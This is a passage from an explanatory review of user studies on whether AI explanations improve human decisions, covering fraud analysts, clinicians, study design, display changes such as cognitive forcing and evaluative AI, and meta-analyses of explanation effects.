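The study's own values came from the retailer's data and from talking to the analysts afterwards. A longer 2022 version of the paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, gives the reasons. Customers came back 2.3 times a year on average, so the researchers set λ at 3 to cover several years. They set β at 0.5 because the data couldn't show how often a rejected customer paid another way, and δ at 0.1 because the retailer rarely lost customers over a rejection. An approved fraud costs three times its value, since it can attract more fraud and lead to penalties from card companies. (Both versions print α as −3, but the formula needs +3, or missing a fraud would reduce the loss.)

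With these values, missing a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as rejecting a legitimate payment of the same size. Some of the numbers are close to guesses, but the researchers report that changing them didn't alter their findings. A hospital would find it harder to agree on how many needless calls to a physician are as bad as one missed patient. It still has to choose a number, because plain accuracy counts one needless call as being as bad as one missed patient.

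### What changed in the later fraud study

The same three analysts reviewed payments they hadn't seen before. This time 15% were fraudulent, each display had 500 payments, and analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers counted an escalated payment as correct but added ten minutes to its decision time.

| Display | Money lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time (seconds) |
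|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

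None of the real explanations reduced the loss compared with the score alone, and the differences between them were not significant. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss, so a study that measured only accuracy would have ranked it first.

The score saved the analysts 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations (3.7% of 600 seconds), so the analysts' own reading time fell by only about six. SHAP and TreeInterpreter then added 16 and 14 seconds, and both increases were significant.

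The analysts said they were sure of their decision for 24% of payments when they saw only the score, and for 27% to 36% when they also saw a real explanation. They rated the information much worse when the explanation was random or irrelevant, so they could evidently tell real explanations from fake ones, but this didn't lead to better decisions. Researchers who relied on ratings would have recommended all three explanation methods.

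Amarasinghe and colleagues and the 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues agree fairly well on the value of explanations, although the later paper describes its conclusions as drastically different. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the 2021 study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but its table marks no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone, and Jesus and colleagues write that the improvement was not significant. The two studies disagree about the effect of the score. The significant change in accuracy in the 2021 study was a fall from 62.0% to 51.0% when the analysts got the score, and it was significant only at a lenient threshold (P = 0.08). In the later study, the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points.

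Some of the remaining differences could come from the study's design. Because there were only three analysts, the researchers assigned payments rather than people to the displays, and the analysts went through the displays in a fixed order: details only, then the score, then the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. Practice could therefore account for part of the time the score saved. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by the end the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

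Each display also showed different payments. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, calculated that if the fraud model had decided alone, the retailer would have lost 10.2% on the payments shown with TreeInterpreter and 16.4% on those shown with LIME. LIME's poor result may therefore be partly due to harder or more expensive cases. Showing the same cases under every display, to different people, avoids this problem, but doing this well takes more than three people.

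### How many decisions are enough

A study can fail to find a benefit because it is too small. Jesus and colleagues chose 300 payments per explanation to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points. They observed gains of 5.5 to 8.7 points over the score alone, so it isn't surprising that none was significant.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is roughly

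n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall in frauds caught from 50% to 40%, a study needs about 384 frauds per display. At a 15% fraud rate that means about 2,560 payments. The later fraud study had 500, of which only about 75 were fraudulent, and with the values the researchers chose, missed frauds account for most of the loss. The drop from 49% of frauds caught with the score to about 39% with explanations could be chance, or it could be serious harm that the study was too small to confirm. Its results are good evidence that explanations took time, and weaker evidence that they made no difference to the loss.

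Detecting a small improvement takes a very large study. In the last section's invented example, the explanation raised the nurses' correct answers from 78% to 80%, and confirming that would take about 6,500 decisions per group. Confirming an improvement to 83% would take about 980.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can work out the most an explanation could add. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation is calculated from the case and the prediction, so a perfect reasoner who had both would learn nothing new from it. It can therefore help people only by making information they already have easier to use. The most it could add is the difference between how well people perform without it and how well a perfect reasoner would perform with the same information.

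In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5. Making the best use of the patient's data would score about 0.12 more than treating every patient alike, an improvement of roughly 25%, so an explanation has some room to help.

They recommend a pilot in which people work without explanations, to see how much of that room is left. When they applied the method to the beer and book reviews that Bansal and colleagues had used, they found that the explanations contained almost nothing people weren't already using, and that their measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. The researchers could have predicted this from a pilot and avoided testing explanations on a task where they could help little.

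### Many decisions by the same person

The formula for n assumes that every decision is independent, but one nurse's decisions resemble each other. A cautious nurse calls the physician for nearly everyone. If each nurse works with only one display, the effective number of decisions is the total divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per nurse and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same nurse. Suppose ρ is 0.05. Sixty nurses who judge 20 cases each make 1,200 decisions, worth about 615 independent ones. Twelve nurses who judge 100 cases each also make 1,200, but these are worth only about 200. It is usually better to recruit more people than to give each person more cases.

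If every nurse uses both displays, researchers can compare each nurse's decisions across the two, so differences between nurses in general caution or skill don't affect the comparison. However, experience with one display carries over to the other. A nurse who learns from the explanations that the score ignores recent exercise will remember it when the explanations are gone. Even with a single display, one case can affect the next. *Evaluating prediction based interventions* (2025) shows that under several plausible models of how people use predictions, one person's decisions depend on each other, which can distort the estimated effect. Researchers can reduce the carry-over by giving each nurse one display for a whole block of cases and randomising which comes first. They can then check whether the order mattered.

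The analysis should then allow for differences between people and between cases. A common choice is

log-odds of a correct decision = a + b × explanation + nurse + patient + (nurse's own response × explanation)

The explanation term is 1 if the nurse saw the explanation and 0 if not, so b is the explanation's average effect. The nurse and patient terms account for differences in nurses' skill and in the difficulty of patients' cases. The last term allows the explanation to help some nurses and harm others, as it did in the ultrasound study. Researchers who leave this term out may report far more certainty than a handful of participants can justify.

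Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted their decision times for the analyst and the value of the payment, and the slowdowns barely changed (15.9 seconds for SHAP and 14.2 for TreeInterpreter). This makes it unlikely that one unusually fast analyst produced the result. It doesn't show how other analysts would respond, but that hardly matters for this retailer, because the three in the study were the only analysts available for the system. It matters more for another company, which would be generalizing from a sample of three.

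### When participants can't know the right answer

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that many studies like these don't justify the common conclusion that people relied on the AI too much or made biased decisions, because participants didn't have enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know the options, how the researchers will score each result, and how likely each outcome is given what they see. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that found fault with people's choices, only ten provided all this information in at least one condition.

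One of their invented examples is a study in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Under one scoring rule, booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late, while not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. If p is the chance of a delay, booking is better when

0.5(1 − p) − p > −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p

which means when p is below about 36%. Under a simpler rule that charges $0.50 for any mistake, booking is better whenever p is below 50%. For a flight with a 40% chance of delay, the two rules give opposite answers. Someone who doesn't know the rule has to guess, and the researchers may then record a reasonable guess as an error.

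Besides knowing the rule, participants need the information to apply it. In Hullman and colleagues' flight-delay example, people who see explanations follow wrong advice more often than people who see only the prediction and its confidence, and the researchers in the example call this over-reliance. But nobody told the participants how often flights are late or exactly what the model's "confidence" meant, so they couldn't have calculated the chance of a delay however carefully they thought.

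If a study relies on professionals to know such things from their work, Hullman and colleagues argue, it also tests whether their background beliefs match the researchers' data. In the 2021 fraud study, for example, analysts who were shown the score approved about 77% of the payments in a sample that was half fraud. That would be poor judgement if they knew the sample's fraud rate, but sensible if they expected the usual rate.

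The criticism has limits, which Hullman and colleagues acknowledge. If researchers assign displays at random and one group does better, the display caused the difference, whether or not the participants knew the scoring rule. A hospital deciding whether to switch an explanation on mainly needs that comparison. It also needs a defined right answer if it wants to explain why people did badly or estimate how much better they could have done.

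For the deterioration alert, the researchers could tell nurses that one alert in five is correct and that missing a deteriorating patient counts as much as nine needless calls. The best rule is to call whenever the risk is above 10% (1/(1 + 9)). The average alert carries a 20% risk, so a nurse with no other information should call every time. The explanation can improve decisions only by helping nurses recognise alerts whose real risk is below 10%. Working this out before the study might persuade the hospital to test a different display or to revise its nine-to-one figure.

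### Cheaper substitutes for professionals

Nurses and fraud analysts have little time, so researchers often recruit members of the public instead or set an easier task. A common one is predicting the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people did this task did not indicate whether the explanations helped them make real decisions. Lay people can also respond differently from professionals. In the dermatology trials, written rationales helped lay people most and physicians least. Researchers can still use members of the public to find out whether a display is confusing, provided that reading it takes no professional knowledge.

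Another substitute is a simulated user, a program trained to make the decision from the same information a person would see. Martin and colleagues built simulated users for the fraud task, training each one on 1,000 payments and testing it on 500. Their loss was 9.7% without explanations, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP and 10.3% with LIME. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so there was no clear benefit from explanations in the simulation, as in the study with real analysts.

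This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program with enough training data can learn from the payment details everything the explanation contains. The simulation will therefore tend to show no benefit even if people would have found the explanation useful. The simulated users were also at best slightly better than the fraud score at predicting the analysts' individual decisions. With SHAP, they ranked a payment that an analyst called fraudulent above one the analyst accepted 73% of the time, compared with 70% for the score. With the other two methods, they did slightly worse than the score. Martin and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

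More recently, Kenny and colleagues tried using language models that can also process images in place of human participants. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier studies and compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), averaged 0.65 across models and studies. Agreement was highest on how likely people were to watch a recommended film (0.76).

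The results were less impressive for decision support. In Chen and colleagues' income task, people did best with similar cases, next best unaided and worst with LIME. The average correlation with this order was 0.67, but only four of the 14 models reproduced it fully, and nine scored exactly 0.5. Three of the six possible orders score 0.5 or better, so a random guess would do at least as well as those nine models half the time. The researchers left the companion task, guessing professions from biographies, out of their main results because the models were so accurate unaided that explanations could do little to improve their accuracy.

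Agreement was also uncertain for the one study with healthcare professionals, in which 70 participants used different explanations to improve a model's training data. Only five models had a confidence interval entirely above zero. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had matched the human order exactly on the income task, scored −0.5 in this study. A model's success in one study therefore doesn't reliably show whether it can stand in for people in another.

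Kenny and colleagues also report that 100 simulated responses are usually enough for a stable ranking. A larger sample from the same model would give much the same order, but people might not agree with it. They present the method as an addition to user testing, and warn that rankings are fragile when the explanations differ little in their effects on people. Differences between AI-only support and AI with explanation are usually small, and Chen and colleagues' study had no AI-only group, so nobody has yet shown that models can predict these differences. A hospital with ten draft displays could reasonably use several models to discard the weakest, but it would still need to test the best one with nurses to find out whether it is better than showing the score alone.

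## Changing the display and the order of work

If nurses do no better with an explanation than with the score alone, the hospital can drop the explanation to save reading time, or present it differently. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) treats generating an explanation and presenting it as separate stages, so the same attributions can appear as a chart, a sentence or an answer to a question. Developers can also change when users see the advice and whether they later learn how the case turned out. The right change depends on whether users were rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice.

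### Wording

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three displays on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about short case descriptions before and after seeing the system's advice. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values. This finding is useful to a hospital whose doctors ignore a good system, but it doesn't show that the doctors made better decisions, and clinical explanations could make over-reliance worse.

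It is also unclear whether the doctors were responding to format or content, since a clinical explanation can be easier to read than a SHAP chart but can also contain medical reasons that the chart lacks. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the two with members of the public and medical students. Participants first seemed to trust Occlusion-1, another explanation method, more than SHAP and to understand it better. Once the researchers accounted for format, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart, so much of the preference was probably for text.

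Some problems with charts are easy to fix. The heart specialists Haas and colleagues interviewed liked the SHAP chart, but several didn't understand its axis labels and units until someone explained them. Some also wanted to see normal ranges. "Breathing rate 26 (normal 12 to 20)" takes little more space than "Breathing rate 26" and lets a nurse judge both the reading and the model's use of it.

The tone of an explanation can also matter. In *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Cabitza (2027) tested three framings with 52 participants, described as obstetric nurses, across 15 clinical scenarios. One framing stressed the gains from following the advice, another stressed the losses from not following it, and the third was neutral. Participants made more accurate diagnoses with either the gain or the loss framing than with the neutral one. The loss framing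 increased appropriate reliance the most, but it often increased automation bias too.

Cabitza recommends such framing only if the AI is reliable. The deterioration alert is right one time in five, so it would not qualify. "Ignoring this alert could cost the patient's life" is true of some alerts, but it doesn't help the nurse work out which ones.

### Amount of detail

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, added detail to the AI display step by step. Twenty-eight clinicians, including 17 radiologists and five oncologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images with each version of the display, starting without AI. The AI model was 81% accurate.

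| What the AI display contained | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% |
| The same, with the tumour's estimated location | 66.3% |
| The same, with areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% |

Clinicians did better with any of these displays than without AI. But adding the location to the diagnosis cut their accuracy by about 7 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. The fullest display also made decisions about 55% slower, and clinicians found it harder to understand. With the first display that included a location, clinicians' accuracy fell but their average agreement with the AI hardly changed. They may have been agreeing with it in the wrong cases, or that set of images may have been harder.

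Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so tiredness could explain part of the fall, although practice should have had the opposite effect. The study is reasonable evidence against assuming that more detail is safer, but weaker evidence that showing locations in particular is harmful.

Confidence scores have a similar problem. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2026), a later article apparently on the same experiment, reports that high confidence scores raised trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Low scores made clinicians slower and more cautious. People should trust the AI's advice more when the score is high and be more cautious when it is low, provided that high scores mean fewer errors. Developers should check this before showing the scores.

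More detail looked better in a study of insulin doses by He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patient records, first alone, then with the AI's dose, then with the dose and an explanation. At least a week separated the stages. The researchers measured errors against the doses that a panel of three specialists chose:

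| | No AI | AI's dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Clinicians' confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement in accuracy from the second stage to the third was not statistically significant, and practice with the same records could have produced some of it. Most of the benefit went to the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years' experience. The four seniors improved little, although their confidence also rose.

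For ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with false ones by shuffling the factors and their contributions. The benefit shrank or reversed on a score combining accuracy and confidence, and junior clinicians were especially vulnerable. The people helped most by good explanations may therefore also be the most harmed by bad ones. A hospital that gives explanations only to its trainees should check them especially carefully.

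In the main study, specialists reviewed early versions of the explanations, and the researchers turned their objections into constraints on the calculation. Developers should also be wary of copying this feature. One patient's post-lunch blood sugar, for example, had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L after staff cut the lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3. This combination counted as a reason to give less insulin in the first version, but as a reason to give more once the constraints were added, which makes medical sense.

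But the constraints changed the explanation and not the model that chose the dose. If the model did use the combination the wrong way round, the correction hid a fault that doctors needed to know about. Developers who find an implausible explanation should test the model before they edit the explanation.

### When a longer explanation helps

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit from written explanations on one task and none on another. The successful task used LSAT questions. The researchers randomly assigned 80 people to four displays and chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten:

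| Display | Accuracy | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped in both kinds of case, unlike most explanations in earlier sections. With them, people also did better than the AI's own 60%. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader can find the step that fails.

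In a study of 100 people solving visual puzzles in five groups, no explanation or probability display did significantly better than the AI's answer alone. In a separate study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

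These were puzzles rather than professional decisions, and the LSAT groups had only 20 people each. Still, the contrast suggests that designers could test a draft display by asking whether the user can check each statement against something on the screen or at the bedside. A nurse can check "Breathing rate 26 at 14:10" this way, but has no way to check the 20 in "Breathing contributed 20 points".

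### Conversation instead of a dashboard

A conversational display lets users ask for the detail they want. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. A language model matches the user's question to a method, such as SHAP or a counterfactual search, runs it and summarises the result. A dashboard presents results from the same methods in charts.

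The 57 participants had experience with AI, but the paper doesn't describe them as professional drone operators. Each judged 20 alerts, of which the system had classified 14 correctly. One group of 19 saw only the system's verdict, and the other two groups, also of 19, each used one of the interfaces:

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switch rate | 35% | 50% | 48% |
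| Hold rate | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both interfaces made people more accurate, but always following the system would have given 70% accuracy, so much of the gain probably came from people following it more often. People who used the conversational interface almost never kept a correct answer when the system disagreed, yet they rated it slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 versus 3.90 out of 5).

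The comparison between the two interfaces is uncertain. The published tests cover all three groups at once, and with 19 people per group, the gap between hold rates of 29% and 11% could be chance. The test statistics for reliance also look too large for 57 people, possibly because the analysis treated several results from each person as independent. The safest reading is that conversation does not remedy over-reliance and may make it worse.

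### Splitting the advice into parts

Some systems combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and a patient's blood tests. Showing a separate verdict for each could warn users when the sources conflict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the study of used-car prices, tested this with 240 members of the public. A language model judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and half saw all three. The researchers crossed this with written explanations, giving four groups of 60:

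| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Three verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Three verdicts, each explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

With the fullest display, participants were the most accurate overall but caught the AI's errors least often. The AI was right about 75% of the cars, so following it more often raised overall accuracy.

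When the separate verdicts agreed, people who saw them followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, but overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. Seeing the verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted. Participants seem to have treated agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. The same language model also produced all the verdicts, so it could repeat one mistake in each of them.

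The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability. A hospital could do this if its records showed, for example, that the system was wrong twice as often when the scan and blood tests disagreed. Without such a record, the doctor can learn very little from a conflict.

### Making people think before they see the advice

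Changing the text won't help users who don't read it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely study each explanation, and instead form a general view of whether the AI is competent. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements at the moment of decision. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are familiar examples. They tried three versions:

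- **Decide first:** users give an answer, then see the AI's suggestion and can change theirs.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** the suggestion appears only if the user clicks a button.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made the right suggestion for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

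| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | With cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI still did much better. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that people using the forcing designs did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The trade-off would be better with a less accurate AI or where accepting a wrong suggestion is especially harmful. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

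Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Their average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were slightly lower, but not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI less and liked the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong.

The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on the full task, including the replacement, rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought. The rise from 3% to 6% among the others was not significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add mental load and lower performance.

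The experiment used lay people and had no group that saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. For professionals, the closest evidence comes from the dermatology trial, where seeing the AI's output first seemed to do harm when the AI was wrong, though the detailed results were uncertain.

Deciding first suits a radiologist, who can read the scan before opening the AI's report. It works less well with an alert, because the alert is what prompts the nurse to look at the patient. The screen could still hide the 55% and its explanation until the nurse has checked the patient and chosen "call" or "don't call". A 30-second wait is impractical if the nurse has only 30 seconds.

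### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a larger change. Most systems recommend an answer and then justify it. This can fix people's attention on one possibility, and it offers little help to someone who has a different one in mind. In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the user considers several possibilities and the system supplies the evidence for and against each, without recommending one.

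The argument rests on research showing that experts usually begin by intuitively identifying a few likely answers, then look for evidence to test each one. Miller therefore doubts that systems should simply push people towards slow, analytical thinking, as cognitive forcing tries to do. In one study Miller cites, doctors diagnosed stomach and bowel conditions better by intuition than by testing hypotheses step by step.

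For the invented patient, such a display might help the physician after the nurse has called:

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Serious infection | Fast breathing, low blood pressure | Normal temperature |
| Internal bleeding | Fast breathing, low blood pressure, surgery yesterday | Steady haemoglobin |
| Recent exertion | Patient had just climbed out of bed | Blood pressure still low after ten minutes' rest |

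The deterioration score could not produce this table, because it predicts only that something will go wrong. Developers would need a model that relates findings to each cause. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for skin cancer images using weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis. The weight is the logarithm of how many times as likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Suppose low blood pressure is four times as common in patients with a serious infection as in others, and a normal temperature is half as common. With logarithms to base 2, the weights are +2 and −1. If the findings are independent, the total of +1 doubles the odds of infection, which would raise a probability of 1 in 5 to 1 in 3.

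A table that gives each cause equal space could make all three seem equally likely unless it also shows such weights. But users can add up the weights, which gives them something close to a recommendation again.

Evidence that the approach improves decisions is still lacking. Miller reports that all but three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred an adviser who worked this way, but their preference doesn't show that they would make better decisions with one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested the approach and found no improvement in decisions. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against, so the proposal may fail for the same reason as ordinary explanations.

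Withholding the recommendation also has a drawback. In many of the trials in earlier sections, the AI was more accurate than the people using it, and its prediction was the most useful thing on the screen. A display without the prediction would have to help people a great deal in other ways to make up for its absence.

Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that the approach takes more effort and that some people may prefer a simple recommendation. It might suit a tumour board or a complicated loan decision, but a nurse with 30 seconds would be better off with an alert.

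### Telling people how past cases turned out

People can't learn when to doubt a system if they never find out when it was wrong. The car buyers got no feedback, so they couldn't discover that agreement between the verdicts meant nothing. Rezaeian and colleagues cite an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which feedback on outcomes had a stronger and more reliable effect on trust and performance than explanations did.

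Feedback is harder to give at work. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and on a hospital ward, successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. One person's experience is also a poor guide to a system's accuracy. If one alert in five is right, a nurse who gets ten alerts has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of seeing no correct ones, and could then reasonably conclude that the system is useless.

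A monthly summary for the whole ward would be steadier. It could show that 40 of the last 200 alerts were right, and that in half of the false alerts the patient had just been moving. The second fact is more useful because it gives nurses something to look for in the next case.

### What to try first

| Problem in the test | First change to try | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept wrong advice | Have them decide before they see it | Takes effort, and may make them reject some right advice |
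| Users reject right advice | Replace the chart with a short clinical explanation | They may accept more wrong advice too |
| Users follow all advice more, right or wrong | Remove reassuring cues, and add facts they can check against the case | They may have no time to check |
| Users misread the display | Label the units and add normal ranges | Won't help if the explanation itself is wrong |
| Decisions are slower but no better | Cut detail, or show the prediction alone | Users may miss the explanation and like the system less |
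| Only junior staff benefit | Show the explanation to them and let others open it | Juniors are more easily misled by a faulty one |
| Users fix on one diagnosis and have time to think | Show evidence for and against several | No improvement in the experiment described here |
| Users don't learn where the system fails | Report past errors and what they had in common | Outcomes may be late, missing or changed by treatment |

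## What the surveys and pooled analyses show

Single trials can find very different effects of explanations. ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy on law-school test questions by 24 percentage points, while adding a tumour's location to the AI display lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 7 points. Surveys describe or count the results of many such studies, and meta-analyses combine the results into an average. Readers can use both to judge whether a new result is typical.

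### What the surveys count

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that only about 20% of projects that evaluate explanations involve people, and surveys 97 papers that did. In those papers, explanations generally made people feel that they understood the model better, but results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding. Results were also mixed for trust and for decisions made with the AI.

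Clinical studies tend to be small. The 31 that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed typically had fewer than 25 clinicians each. Explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and their confidence in a diagnosis, but often took more mental effort and didn't match how clinicians reason. The survey accepted only papers from highly ranked conferences and journals, so the wider literature may well be weaker.

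Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, screened 8,226 records and found 82 suitable user studies. They wanted to advise developers on what to measure, so their review doesn't estimate how much explanations help.

Ud Din and colleagues do count results. They found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images, and recorded how many reported a benefit:

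| What researchers measured | Studies | Reported a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Clinical decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

The results are weakest for safety, which few studies measured. Both studies with a safety benefit used displays designed to prevent over-reliance, such as one that presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The count for trust is also less encouraging than it looks, because more trust helps only if it is warranted. A review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, cited by Kelly and colleagues, found that confusing or poorly matched explanations can have no effect on clinicians' trust or even reduce it.

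### Why counting positive studies misleads

One of the 23 studies that reported better decisions tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans, with three displays in turn:

| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and heat map | 88.5% |

The count includes this study because accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI support to 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. But the prediction accounts for 5.2 of those 6 percentage points, and the 0.8 points added by the heat map were not statistically significant. Compared with AI-only support, the study would count as showing no effect. A review that mixes the two comparisons can therefore attribute gains to explanations that came from the predictions. When explanations prompted neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

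Counting studies also gives one with four clinicians the same weight as one with 45. Of the 51 imaging studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight at low risk of bias. Those eight are less favourable to explanations than the full set. They include the neurosurgeon study, the breast-image study in which more detail lowered accuracy, and a trial in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing an AI's predictions and heat maps.

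Counting can hide a real benefit too, because a study that is too small to detect the benefit counts as one that found none.

The rules for including studies also affect the result. Ud Din and colleagues left the largest experiment of its kind that they found out of the count because people had made its explanations by hand. The experiment randomly assigned 92 radiologists to different displays and recorded 2,760 decisions. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also excluded 19 studies that used a simulated AI. Such rules make sense for judging existing software, but they remove some of the best-controlled tests of how people respond to explanations.

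### Putting studies on one scale

A meta-analysis first converts each result to a common scale:

standardised difference = (average accuracy with explanation − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment in which people judged the fat content of meals. They were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with the AI's answer alone. The standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies between participants, was about 12 points, so the standardised difference is 6/12 = 0.5.

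The analysis then averages the studies, giving each a weight of

1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the uncertainty in the study's result, which shrinks as the study gets larger, and τ² is how much the true effect varies between studies. Schemmer and colleagues' largest comparison, with 312 people, got 15.7% of the total weight, and a comparison with 18 people got 4.5%. The larger one therefore counted 3.5 times as much as the smaller, but without τ² it would have counted about 18 times as much. Including τ² is reasonable because a heat map for doctors and a list of factors for loan officers probably don't have the same true effect.

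Schemmer and colleagues estimated an average difference of 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30) from 11 comparisons with AI-only support. They counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, whereas Haag counts it as part of AI-only support. Haag's choice seems better for judging explanations because a confidence score gives no reasons.

### The pooled effect of explanations

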